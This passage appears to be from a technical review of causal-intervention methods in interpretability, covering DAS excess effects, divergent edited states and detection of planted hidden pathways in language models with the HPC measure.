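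The choice of target also mattered. Minimizing a squared error with T as the target still produced larger effects than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09 T, because most sites normally transmit only part of T. Using G as the target with the same loss kept the effects close to G.

Even an untrained direction can move the output more than copying the whole state does. Outside the indirect object tasks, patching along the difference of averages gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between those two gave 2.11 times.

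### Separating a route from an excess

Arora and colleagues had already suspected that DAS benefited from its access to the model's outputs, so they tested each method on a control task in which the answers were unrelated words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". In Pythia-6.9b, *selectivity*, the score on the real task minus the score on the control, was 2.48 for DAS, 3.79 for the better of two linear probes, and 4.36 for whole-state patching. DAS had the largest effects but was also much better at producing arbitrary answers.

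Selectivity corrects a task's overall score, but comparing results with whole-state patching can also correct the interpretation of a particular site. In one task, a sentence beginning "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" should continue with "any", while the version beginning "The athlete" should continue with "some". Arora and colleagues inferred from the DAS results in Pythia-1b that information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same route.

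DAS also produced effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching produced at most 0.06 T. Nearly all of the DAS effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed. A researcher with only the DAS results might conclude that the model still relied heavily on the state at "No" in those layers.

### The proposed check

They recommend three steps whenever a researcher reports a learned effect:

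1. Measure G*, the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. At the readout or across a complete layer, this is simply T.
2. Report the learned effect divided by G*. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is above zero but G* is not, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

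They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. Once the researcher has chosen which other part of the sentence to include, the check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. The table gives DAS results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of T. The last row is from a different prompt, about a doctor and a vaccination.

| Site | Learned effect | G* | Ratio | Learned effect, attention fixed |
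|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

Copying the learned direction at "sweet" moves the output no more than copying the whole state does. At "cherished" and at the readout, copying the direction moves the output much more than copying the whole state, but only the effect at "cherished" depends on attention. At "very", copying the direction has a substantial effect that neither the effect of copying the whole state nor changes in attention can explain.

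The comparison works best with a graded measure such as the logit difference, because accuracy can hide an excess. In 317 of the 1,103 combinations where DAS exceeded T at the readout, both DAS and whole-state patching had perfect accuracy.

### Matching the source run's predictions

Bao and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2026, a version of DAS called CDAS. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS patches the same way but trains the direction to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. So if the model gives an answer a probability of 80% on the source prompt, a patch that raises that probability to 99% increases the loss.

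At the readout, CDAS had a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 T, depending on the model, so it removed most of the excess. Individual results still ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T, because matching a whole distribution doesn't guarantee the right average effect on two answers.

CDAS helped much less inside the network. At 4,630 sites, G* was not significantly above zero. CDAS still produced an effect significantly above both zero and G* at 3,720 of these sites, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. The target for CDAS is the source run's complete prediction, even at a site that transmits none of the difference between the prompts, so a researcher can match that prediction more closely and still overstate what the site does.

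### Limits of the comparison

The first-order approximation works well at the readout in most of the models, but not in Gemma-2-9B, where the largest measured effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks. Inside the six small models, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The three-step check doesn't depend on the approximation, because it compares measured effects.

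Whole-state patching is harder to interpret when it covers only part of a layer. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb together at layers 14 and 15 moved the output by 120% to 122% of T, more than replacing the whole review did. The patched run combines states from two prompts, a combination the original model may never produce.

The reference can also understate what the network does. If a later component responds only when three parts of the sentence change together, G* will miss that response because it includes at most two parts. It will also miss information carried by earlier tokens of a phrase, since the patch replaces only the last one. Later components might also compensate for a whole-state patch, as they do for ablations.

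Two signals within the same site might also cancel, as in the dispute over GPT-2 small. Their net effect shows how much the site contributes on the tested prompts, but the model could still represent the property there, and the signals might not cancel on other prompts.

An excess doesn't show that a direction is wrong, either. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small has one, even though there is independent evidence that the name movers read it. The check can show that part of an effect needs another explanation, but identifying the right direction requires other evidence.

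The measurements cover patching in models without instruction tuning, so they don't establish how large the excess is for steering or ablation. The same check would be hard to apply to steering, because the researcher chooses how much to add, and there may be no source prompt whose complete state could serve as a reference.

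## Measuring how far edited states lie from natural ones

The MLP direction in GPT-2 small and the large effects of DAS looked suspicious because of what they did to the output. A more direct check is whether the original model ever produces a state like the edited one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) checked this for three common kinds of edit in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call an edited state *divergent* if it lies outside the range of natural states. Some divergence is harmless, but *pernicious* divergence can lead a researcher to a false explanation.

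### Mixing two natural states

Suppose each state has two numbers and the natural states fill a disc of radius r. A researcher takes the first number from a source state and the second from a target state. If the source lies at the right-hand edge of the disc and the target at the top, the patched state is r to the right of the centre and r above it. Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

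so it lies about 41% further out than any natural state.

Some patched states stay inside the disc. For example, taking the first number from the top state and the second from the right-hand state gives the centre. If the natural states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random pairs produce a patched state outside it.

Grant and colleagues prove more generally that patching is guaranteed to stay within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Patching one coordinate at a time can produce any such combination. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. If the natural states fill a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box, patching between some pair of them can produce an unnatural state.

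A tilted box meets the condition once the coordinates are rotated to line up with its sides, so the rotation in DAS can help. But if some combinations of two properties never occur in real inputs, replacing one property alone will sometimes create them. Patching the whole state avoids this problem at the patched site, but the patched state may still form an unnatural combination with the states at other tokens.

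### Measuring three kinds of edit

The proof shows that patching can create unnatural states, not how far real edits stray. Large departures would be unsurprising, since some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues measured the departure for three methods:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average states in two conditions. They reproduced an experiment on how language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
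- *Sparse autoencoder reconstruction* replaces a state with an approximation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each state from a few directions in a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction has a readable meaning. They used 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model.
- *Boundless DAS* is a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. They used 1,000 states from an earlier experiment in which a Llama-based model judged prices.

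Each edited state had a natural counterpart that it should have resembled. For example, if an edit was meant to swap the attributes of two entities, the counterpart came from a prompt in which the attributes were already swapped.

They compared the edited and natural states by *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the states in one set would have to move to match the other set. If the natural states are 0 and 2 and the edited ones are both 3, one state has to move by 3 and the other by 1, so the average is 2. If an edit turns 0 into 2 and 2 into 0, the distance is zero even though both states have changed, because the set is the same.

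For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural states was larger than a baseline distance between two sets of natural states. With mean-difference patching, the edited states were visibly displaced even in layer 10, where the distance was smallest. Grant and colleagues take these results as evidence that divergence is common, not that the three methods are invalid. The distances can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods are meant to change different things. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is meant to reproduce the state it receives, so any distance it introduces is error.

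### Why some divergence is harmless

An edited state can be very unusual without affecting the output, because later layers may ignore what is unusual about it. In Grant and colleagues' conference talk, the example is a layer that computes two numbers from its input:

(h₁ − h₂, 2h₁ − 2h₂)

Adding the same amount to h₁ and h₂ changes neither result. The states (3, 1) and (103, 101) both give (2, 4), although the second may be far from any natural state. Such changes lie in the layer's null space. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all later computation. They say a change lies in the *behavioural null space* if it leaves the model's final output the same. Researchers may want to make such a change to check that the model ignores a direction.

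Divergence can also be harmless even when later layers respond to it, if the output depends only on which region the state falls in. Suppose the states of one class lie near (1, 3), and their two numbers rise and fall together, as in (0.8, 2.8) and (1.2, 3.2). Patching the first number of the second state into the first state produces (1.2, 2.8), which doesn't occur naturally. If the whole region around (1, 3) belongs to the same class, the network still gives the right answer.

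### A unit that no natural state activates

To show how divergence can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network whose input state has four numbers. Three units read this state, and each applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network sums the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural states, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class B state to turn it into a class A state.

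| State | Values | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

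The edit moves both B states into class A, so it succeeds twice if judged only by the output. But in case 1 the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero on all four natural states. The edited network reaches the right answer through this *hidden pathway*, which the original network never uses to recognise an A.

The score in case 2 comes from u₁, not the silent unit, and u₁ also produces the score of a natural A. The resemblance is only partial, though, because a third of the positive input to u₁ comes from h₄, which is zero in both natural A states. Without that contribution, the score would be zero.

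Grant and colleagues propose checking an edit by moving the edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural states in the intended class. Here both edited states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero. Grant and colleagues take the loss of the effect as confirmation that the silent unit caused it. But the effect also disappears in case 2, where the silent unit played no part.

The state (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the average of the two natural A states, but the network doesn't classify it as an A. Averaging natural states can therefore produce an unnatural one, so the check may remove an effect for reasons unrelated to hidden pathways.

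An edit can also mislead without activating any silent unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the second into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1, exactly the source's output. It would be easy to conclude that h₂ determines the answer, although in the original network the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄.

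The patched state combines individually ordinary numbers in a new way. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. However, the ablation experiments showed partial cancellation in language models, so a milder version of the problem seems plausible.

### An edit that looks safe in one context

Hidden pathways can also prepare a change that appears only later. To illustrate this, Grant and colleagues gave the ReLU network three output classes and a context value c, which represents information from elsewhere:

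A = u₁ + u₂ + ½u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The network chooses the class with the highest score, and A wins ties with B. The table compares a natural A (case 1) with the edited state that activates u₃. Each cell gives the scores for A, B and C, followed by the chosen class.

| Context value c | Natural A | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, −1 → A | 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 → A |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 → A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 → C |
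| 1.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 → C | 0.25, 0.25, 1 → C |

If the researcher tests the edit only at c = 0, it appears to have produced an ordinary A. But C wins only if u₃ and c add up to more than 1.25, and in the edited state u₃ supplies 0.5 of that total. The edited state therefore switches to C once c exceeds 0.75, while this natural A switches only above 1.25, so the edit changes the answer when c is between those values. (Grant and colleagues give 1 as the natural threshold, but C must also beat B's score of 0.25.)

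A change to a representation may leave the output the same in some contexts but alter it in others, which Grant and colleagues call a *dormant behavioural change*. Because no one can test every context, the behavioural null space is hard to establish by experiment. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing edits in varied contexts.

### Harm depends on the claim

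Whether an edited state is misleading depends on the conclusion drawn from it. In their talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. The edit that activates u₃ is good evidence that the network contains a pathway that can produce an A, and is misleading only as evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

A change that doesn't affect the output can still make a more detailed explanation wrong. Suppose two later units respond to an edit and their effects cancel out. The output stays the same, so the edit is harmless for a claim about the network's overall behaviour. But a researcher who inferred what each unit does from its response to the edit could be wrong about both.

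This makes it difficult to automate the distinction, because a program that sees only states and outputs doesn't know what the researcher wants to conclude. Grant and colleagues offer an approximate procedure for cases in which the null space is the right criterion:

1. Find the nearest natural states in the intended class and the main directions in which they vary.
2. Subtract the part of the edited state that these directions can account for. What remains is the divergence.
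3. Add the divergence to other natural states, and call it harmless if the output barely changes on any of them.

In the ReLU example, the remainder is −0.5 in the fourth coordinate for case 1 and +0.5 for case 2. Adding either to the natural A state (1, 0, 1, 0) raises its score from 0.25 to 0.5. With a strict tolerance, the procedure would classify both edits as harmful, so it doesn't distinguish the edit that used the silent unit from the one that didn't. Grant and colleagues also warn that the procedure may fail where dormant changes are likely.

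*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), uses a simpler rule. It measures a patched state's *Mahalanobis distance* from the natural average, which is the distance scaled by how much natural states vary in each direction, and flags any state whose distance exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score, and harmless otherwise.

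Under this rule, almost any successful edit that produces a divergent state counts as pernicious, and a dormant change counts as harmless. The threshold also looks too low for large states. If natural states form a bell-shaped cloud in 768 dimensions, a typical state is about 28 units from the average, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them unless the library adjusts for the number of dimensions.

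In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that common distance measures did not reliably identify edits that succeeded through hidden pathways, so distance alone is not a dependable check on an edit.

### Training edits to resemble natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce harmful divergence while learning the edit, rather than detect it afterward. Nothing in standard DAS favors a natural state over an unnatural one that gives the same answer, so their *counterfactual latent* (CL) loss adds a natural state as a target.

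The network from the first section that adds three numbers shows how this works. Patching an intermediate sum of 9 into the run on 1, 3 and 5 should create a state with an intermediate sum of 9 and a third number of 5. The network produces such states by itself on inputs like 4, 5, 5 and 3, 6, 5. The target t is the average of these natural states, and the loss for an edited state e is

½‖e − t‖² − ½cos(e, t)

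The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as it. The researcher multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

With small weights, the CL loss reduced the earth mover's distance in the price experiment without lowering IIA. The existing data contained few natural states with the required combinations of values, so Grant and colleagues generated a suitable input for each edit. Generating such inputs may be harder when the property is less easy to control than a price.

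They then tested a modified version that applies the loss only to the parts of the state that represent the hypothesis's variables and uses no information about the output. The test used artificial states with two meaningful numbers and 16 numbers of random noise. A small network sorted the states into ten classes, and the researchers tested each learned edit on classes they had left out of its training.

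| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Right output only (DAS) | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| CL loss only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

Both edits gave almost perfect answers, so accuracy alone would not have shown that one produced much more natural states than the other. The comparison somewhat favors the CL loss, because Grant and colleagues kept the DAS solution with the best accuracy but the CL solution with the smallest distance.

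A harder test used two groups of four classes, one tightly clustered and one more spread out. A separate network and edit were trained on each group, and the edit was then tested on the other group. Edits trained with the CL loss transferred better. In a regression over 30 trained edits, the distance between edited and natural states accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA, with lower accuracy at larger distances. The regression's errors are strongly skewed, so a few poor edits may account for much of the relationship. The edits also differed in their training objectives, so it is hard to attribute the difference in accuracy to distance itself.

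Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they still have no reliable way to classify harmful divergence. The CL loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they have tested the modified version only in simple, artificial settings. They still think a large enough set of test edits will suffice for many practical projects.

The target of an edit also needs checking. In the ReLU network, the average of the two natural A states is not an A state, so an edit trained to reach that average would fail. A researcher can catch this by running the target through the later layers before training.

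The CL loss could also help reveal that a hypothesis is false. Under the invented grammar rule, feminine subjects take plural verbs, but the natural states for sentences about women lead to singular verbs. The CL loss would pull the edit towards those states, while the DAS loss would push it towards a plural verb. If no edit could make both losses low, that would be a sign that the model doesn't follow the rule.

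### A check in a study of verbal confidence

Interpretability studies have begun to report how far their edits move the model's states. One example is *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which investigates how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces the confidence it expresses in words. The researchers showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

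The model might assess the answer only when asked for a rating, or it might do so earlier and store the result. Kumaran and colleagues suspected that it stored the result at the line break immediately after the answer, before the prompt mentioned confidence.

They tested this on answers the model had rated highly. First they replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest rating. Then they restored the original state at a single token and layer. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token had essentially no effect (−1.4%).

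To check whether their edits had merely disrupted the model, they measured the *cosine similarity* between states, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. For steering, patching and mean ablation at layer 25, the similarity was above 0.99, and the length of the state changed by at most 10%. In the patching experiment, the similarity was 0.999 at both tokens.

If any disturbance of this size near the answer changed the model's confidence, the two tokens should have had similar effects. They didn't, so Kumaran and colleagues reasonably conclude that the result isn't due to generic disruption.

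It doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the line break. The later layers may not read confidence from the next token, so even a very unnatural edit there might have no effect. The patching figure compares the original state with the corrupted one, so it measures how far the corruption shifted each token. The restored state is natural by itself, but the model then combines it with corrupted states at the answer tokens, and the similarity score doesn't measure how natural that combination is.

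Cosine similarity is also an insensitive measure here, because natural states at the line break are nearly parallel. Across pairs of trials, 90% of the similarities lay between about 0.998 and 1.000. Suppose natural states range from (100, −2, 0) to (100, 2, 0), two states with a similarity of 0.9992. If an edit changes (100, 2, 0) to (100, 2, 4), the similarity between the original and edited states is also 0.9992, although the third coordinate is zero in every natural state. The similarities match because the large first coordinate, which all the states share, outweighs the differences in the other two.

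Some edits fell outside the natural range even by this measure. Steering the line break at a strength of 5 gave similarities of 0.992 and 0.994, although Kumaran and colleagues write that the similarities were "well within" the range. A similarity of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees, while the lower end of the natural range corresponds to less than 4 degrees. This matters little for their conclusion, because steering at a strength of 2 stayed within the range and also changed the model's confidence.

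The researchers' best evidence against an artefact comes from another experiment, in which they copied the complete state at the line break from one question to another. They ran each recipient question twice, once with a state from a question with a similar confidence rating and once with a state from a question with a very different rating. Both swaps introduced a natural state from another question, so both should have caused similar general disruption. But when the ratings differed, the model's confidence moved towards the donor's rating by more than the disruption in the matched swaps could explain. At the next token, the donor's confidence had no such effect.

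## Hidden pathways planted in language models to test detection

The confidence study had only indirect evidence against a hidden pathway. The evidence has to be indirect in any ordinary model, because nobody knows which edits produce the right answer through a hidden pathway. This also makes it hard to test a method for detecting such edits, and Grant and colleagues left open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless. To avoid this problem, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in working language models. They could then switch the pathways off and see which edits still succeeded.

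They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the gender task, a prompt like "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he" rather than "she". In the agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". They kept only prompts on which the model preferred the right answer by more than 1 logit. Each edit changed the residual stream at one token. An edit counted as a success if the model switched to the source prompt's answer.

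### How a planted pathway stays silent

In each configuration, Liu and Chen added 24 artificial units two or four layers after the edited site. A unit reads the input x of an MLP layer at the last token, along a direction u:

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

They set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. Suppose u·x never exceeds 4 on these prompts, its standard deviation is 1, and b is 4.5. The unit then outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers don't change. If an edit raises u·x to 5.5, the unit outputs 1. In most of the experiments, an output of 1 changed the logit difference by about 3.

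Half of the units read directions in which natural states vary a lot, so exaggerating a natural change can activate them. The other half read directions in which natural states hardly vary, like the dormant direction in the dispute over GPT-2 small. Some units push towards the answer the edit should produce, which makes a false hypothesis look right.

The units are silent on the benchmark prompts, but other text might activate them. "Hidden" therefore means hidden on a particular set of prompts.

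The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

- *Silent* pathways are new units that write directly to the model's output.
- *Hijack* pathways feed into one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the same input over 64 such neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within the range of values it takes on benchmark prompts.

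When a silent, hijack or distributed pathway is active, it is *visible*, meaning that individual neurons or planted units leave their natural range. An in-range pathway keeps every neuron within its natural range, and only the combination of activations is unnatural.

### Labelling the edits

Liu and Chen ran each edited prompt with the pathways on and again with them off. Suppose an edit is meant to produce "she", and "she" leads "he" by 3 logits with the pathways on but by only 1 with them off. The pathways supplied 2 of the 3 logits. Liu and Chen call such an edit *pathway-dominated*, because the pathways supplied more than half of the lead. If "he" leads with the pathways off, the edit is also a *wrong-mechanism success*, because it would have failed without them.

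They made 1,405,500 edits, including unlabeled ones in models without planted pathways. The edits included whole-state patches, mean-difference patches at up to five times their normal strength, and DAS patches at up to four times. Because they deliberately exaggerated many of the edits, the share of wrong-mechanism successes in the benchmark doesn't indicate how common such successes are in ordinary research.

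### Distance from natural states

The obvious way to detect an edit that succeeds through the wrong mechanism is to measure how unnatural the edited state is. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and a local-PCA distance, which is how far the edited state lies outside the main directions in which its 30 nearest natural neighbours vary.

They evaluated each detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

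On the gender task, both distances scored below chance in every model and for every family, between 0.21 and 0.46. A score of 0.21 means that the genuine success is the more unnatural of the two about 79% of the time. On the agreement task, the distances were also below chance in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B (0.20 to 0.47), and they were close to chance in the Pythia models (0.47 to 0.62).

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change. If so, the scores depend partly on how strong they made the pathways, and weaker pathways might not produce a result below chance. Reversing the detector to flag the most natural-looking edits would also be unwise, because it would do little better than guessing on agreement in the Pythia models.

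The distances look more useful when the comparison includes failed edits, scoring 0.53 to 0.84 at picking out pathway-dominated edits. But a researcher already knows which edits failed, and needs help identifying the pathway-dominated ones among those that succeeded.

Two more elaborate measures gave inconsistent results. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.68 to 0.82 on the agreement task in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.3 on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B. Grant and colleagues' procedure, which adds the unnatural part of an edited state to other natural states and checks whether the output changes, scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

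Distance measures also produce false alarms. Liu and Chen set each detector to catch 90% of the harmful edits in a small artificial network. The distance measures then flagged 93% to 100% of edits that could not affect the output, compared with 4% for Grant and colleagues' procedure.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own detector examines what the edit does to later layers. *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC) measures how much of the answer's lead depends on neurons that have left their natural range:

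1. For each of the two answers, run the natural prompts that lead to it and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the edited model and note which answer it gives.
3. Run it again, moving any neuron that is outside its range for that answer to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
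4. Calculate how much of the answer's lead has disappeared, and divide by the median lead on natural prompts. If the lead has grown, the score is zero.

The method needs no labels, only natural prompts and access to the model.

As an example, suppose three later neurons a, b and c determine the lead of "she" over "he":

lead = −2 + 2a + 2b + 2c

On natural "she" prompts, the neurons (a, b, c) are either (2, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0). On natural "he" prompts, all three are 0. The winning answer therefore always leads by 2.

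| Neurons after the edit | Lead of "she" | Lead after correction | HPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The first edit produces a natural state, and HPC is correctly zero. The second changes the answer entirely through c, which no natural prompt activates, and returning c to 0 restores "he". The third combines values of a and b that never occur together, but each value is within its own range, so HPC does not detect the edit.

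The last edit exaggerates a neuron that the model does use. This edit gets the same score as the edit through c, even though the answer is still "she" after the correction. A high HPC therefore shows that unnatural activity contributed a lot to the lead, but the answer may not have depended on it.

### How well it detects planted pathways

HPC separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 for visible pathways across all models and both tasks. Each score is an average over configurations. When Liu and Chen instead ranked the edits within each configuration and pooled the ranks, the scores for the gender task in GPT-2 small fell to between 0.68 and 0.77.

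A good result on visible pathways is also expected. With a silent pathway, for example, the correction resets the planted units to zero, which is nearly the same operation Liu and Chen used to create the labels. They therefore treat the visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test. The table gives AUROCs for the gender task.

| Model | Local-PCA distance, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
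|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.30 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The last column shows a variant meant to catch unnatural combinations. Before correcting individual neurons, it moves each later layer's activity to the nearest point that fits the local pattern of natural activity. This helped considerably in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score rose from 0.63 to 0.85. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than chance, although only 6 of the 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to be scored. Liu and Chen consider in-range pathways an open problem.

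Results for individual configurations are noisy. In a rerun of one GPT-2 small configuration with the same code on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC of HPC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The AUROC of the local-PCA distance was well below chance in both runs, at 0.32 and then 0.26.

### What DAS does when a hidden pathway exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS, which searches for an effective edit, on the models with planted pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated when the pathways were visible. In those cases, DAS had found the planted pathway, which the model never uses on the benchmark prompts, rather than the route it does use.

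They also trained a restricted version of DAS to test whether it would report success when there was no genuine signal to find. This version could not use the 32 main directions in which natural states vary at the edited site, or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. The table gives the results for visible pathways, in percent.

| Model | DAS successes through pathways, gender | DAS successes through pathways, agreement | Restricted DAS success rate, gender | Restricted successes through pathways, gender |
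|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 12–26 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16–20 | 76–89 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 14–18 | 92–98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 8–10 | about 100 |

GPT-2 small has a strong natural signal on the agreement task, and DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways there. It used them more in the larger models. On the gender task, in-range pathways accounted for only 6% to 25% of successes.

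These results fit Tanyel and Ayvaz's account of training objectives. DAS's objective keeps improving as the effect grows, and a small change to the planted units produces a large effect. A weaker pathway would presumably account for fewer successes, so the percentages apply to pathways of this strength. But they show that an explanation can have a high success rate on held-out prompts and still be almost entirely wrong.

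A direction can also activate a pathway that played no part in its training. Liu and Chen took DAS directions from the unmodified models and applied them, at varying strengths, to the models with visible pathways. On the gender task, between 31% and 77% of the successes were pathway-dominated. Training a direction on an unmodified model is therefore not enough to prevent this if the researcher later amplifies the edit.

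### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

The CL loss in the previous section keeps the edited state close to natural states. Liu and Chen instead added a penalty to DAS for unnatural activity after the edit. The penalty measures how far activity in the later MLP layers lies from the main directions of variation on natural prompts with the intended answer. They tested it only in GPT-2 small, with the edit in layer 2 and the pathways in layer 4.

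On the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of successes dominated by the pathway from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7% for visible pathways. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could evidently have used the model's own route without the penalty, but the usual objective does not reward doing so.

The penalty helped much less with restricted DAS, which couldn't use the model's main route. The success rate fell from 66% to 17% for hijack pathways, but only from 52.5% to 41% for silent ones and from 34.5% to 30% for distributed ones. Of the remaining successes, 92% to 100% were pathway-dominated. A penalty can steer the search toward a faithful solution over a false one, but the search may still return a false one if no faithful solution is available.

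The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty works for in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS did not rely on them in these runs even without the penalty.

### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Wu and colleagues had already questioned whether the evidence for such effects in real pretrained models was good. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on the four models without planted pathways, adding the indirect object task in all but Pythia-1.4B. They flagged a successful edit if its HPC was above 1, meaning that unnatural activity in later neurons supplied more than a typical natural lead.

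Almost none of the standard edits met this criterion. The highest rate across all edit types, models and tasks was 0.8%, for DAS on the gender task in GPT-2 small. Whole-state patching had no flagged successes. In a smaller test, Liu and Chen flagged 0 of 591 successes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1 of 599 in its instruction-tuned version.

Restricted DAS gave a less uniform result. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when it could not use the single main direction of variation or the usual DAS direction. HPC flagged none of the 2,232 successes as using a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen attribute the successes to the genuine signal extending beyond a few main directions, so that a search can still find part of it when the most obvious ones are excluded.

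In Qwen2.5-7B, however, HPC flagged about 30% of the successes on agreement. The table shows how this share depended on the number of main directions excluded.

| Directions excluded | Agreement: flagged / successes | Gender: flagged / successes | Indirect object: flagged / successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 / 154 | 10 / 71 | 0 / 206 |
| 4 | 47 / 155 | 8 / 69 | 0 / 140 |
| 32 | 2 / 55 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 14 |

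The first two agreement results come from the same sites and random seeds, so they are better read as one finding. Restricted DAS also succeeded on only 6% of agreement examples in those runs.

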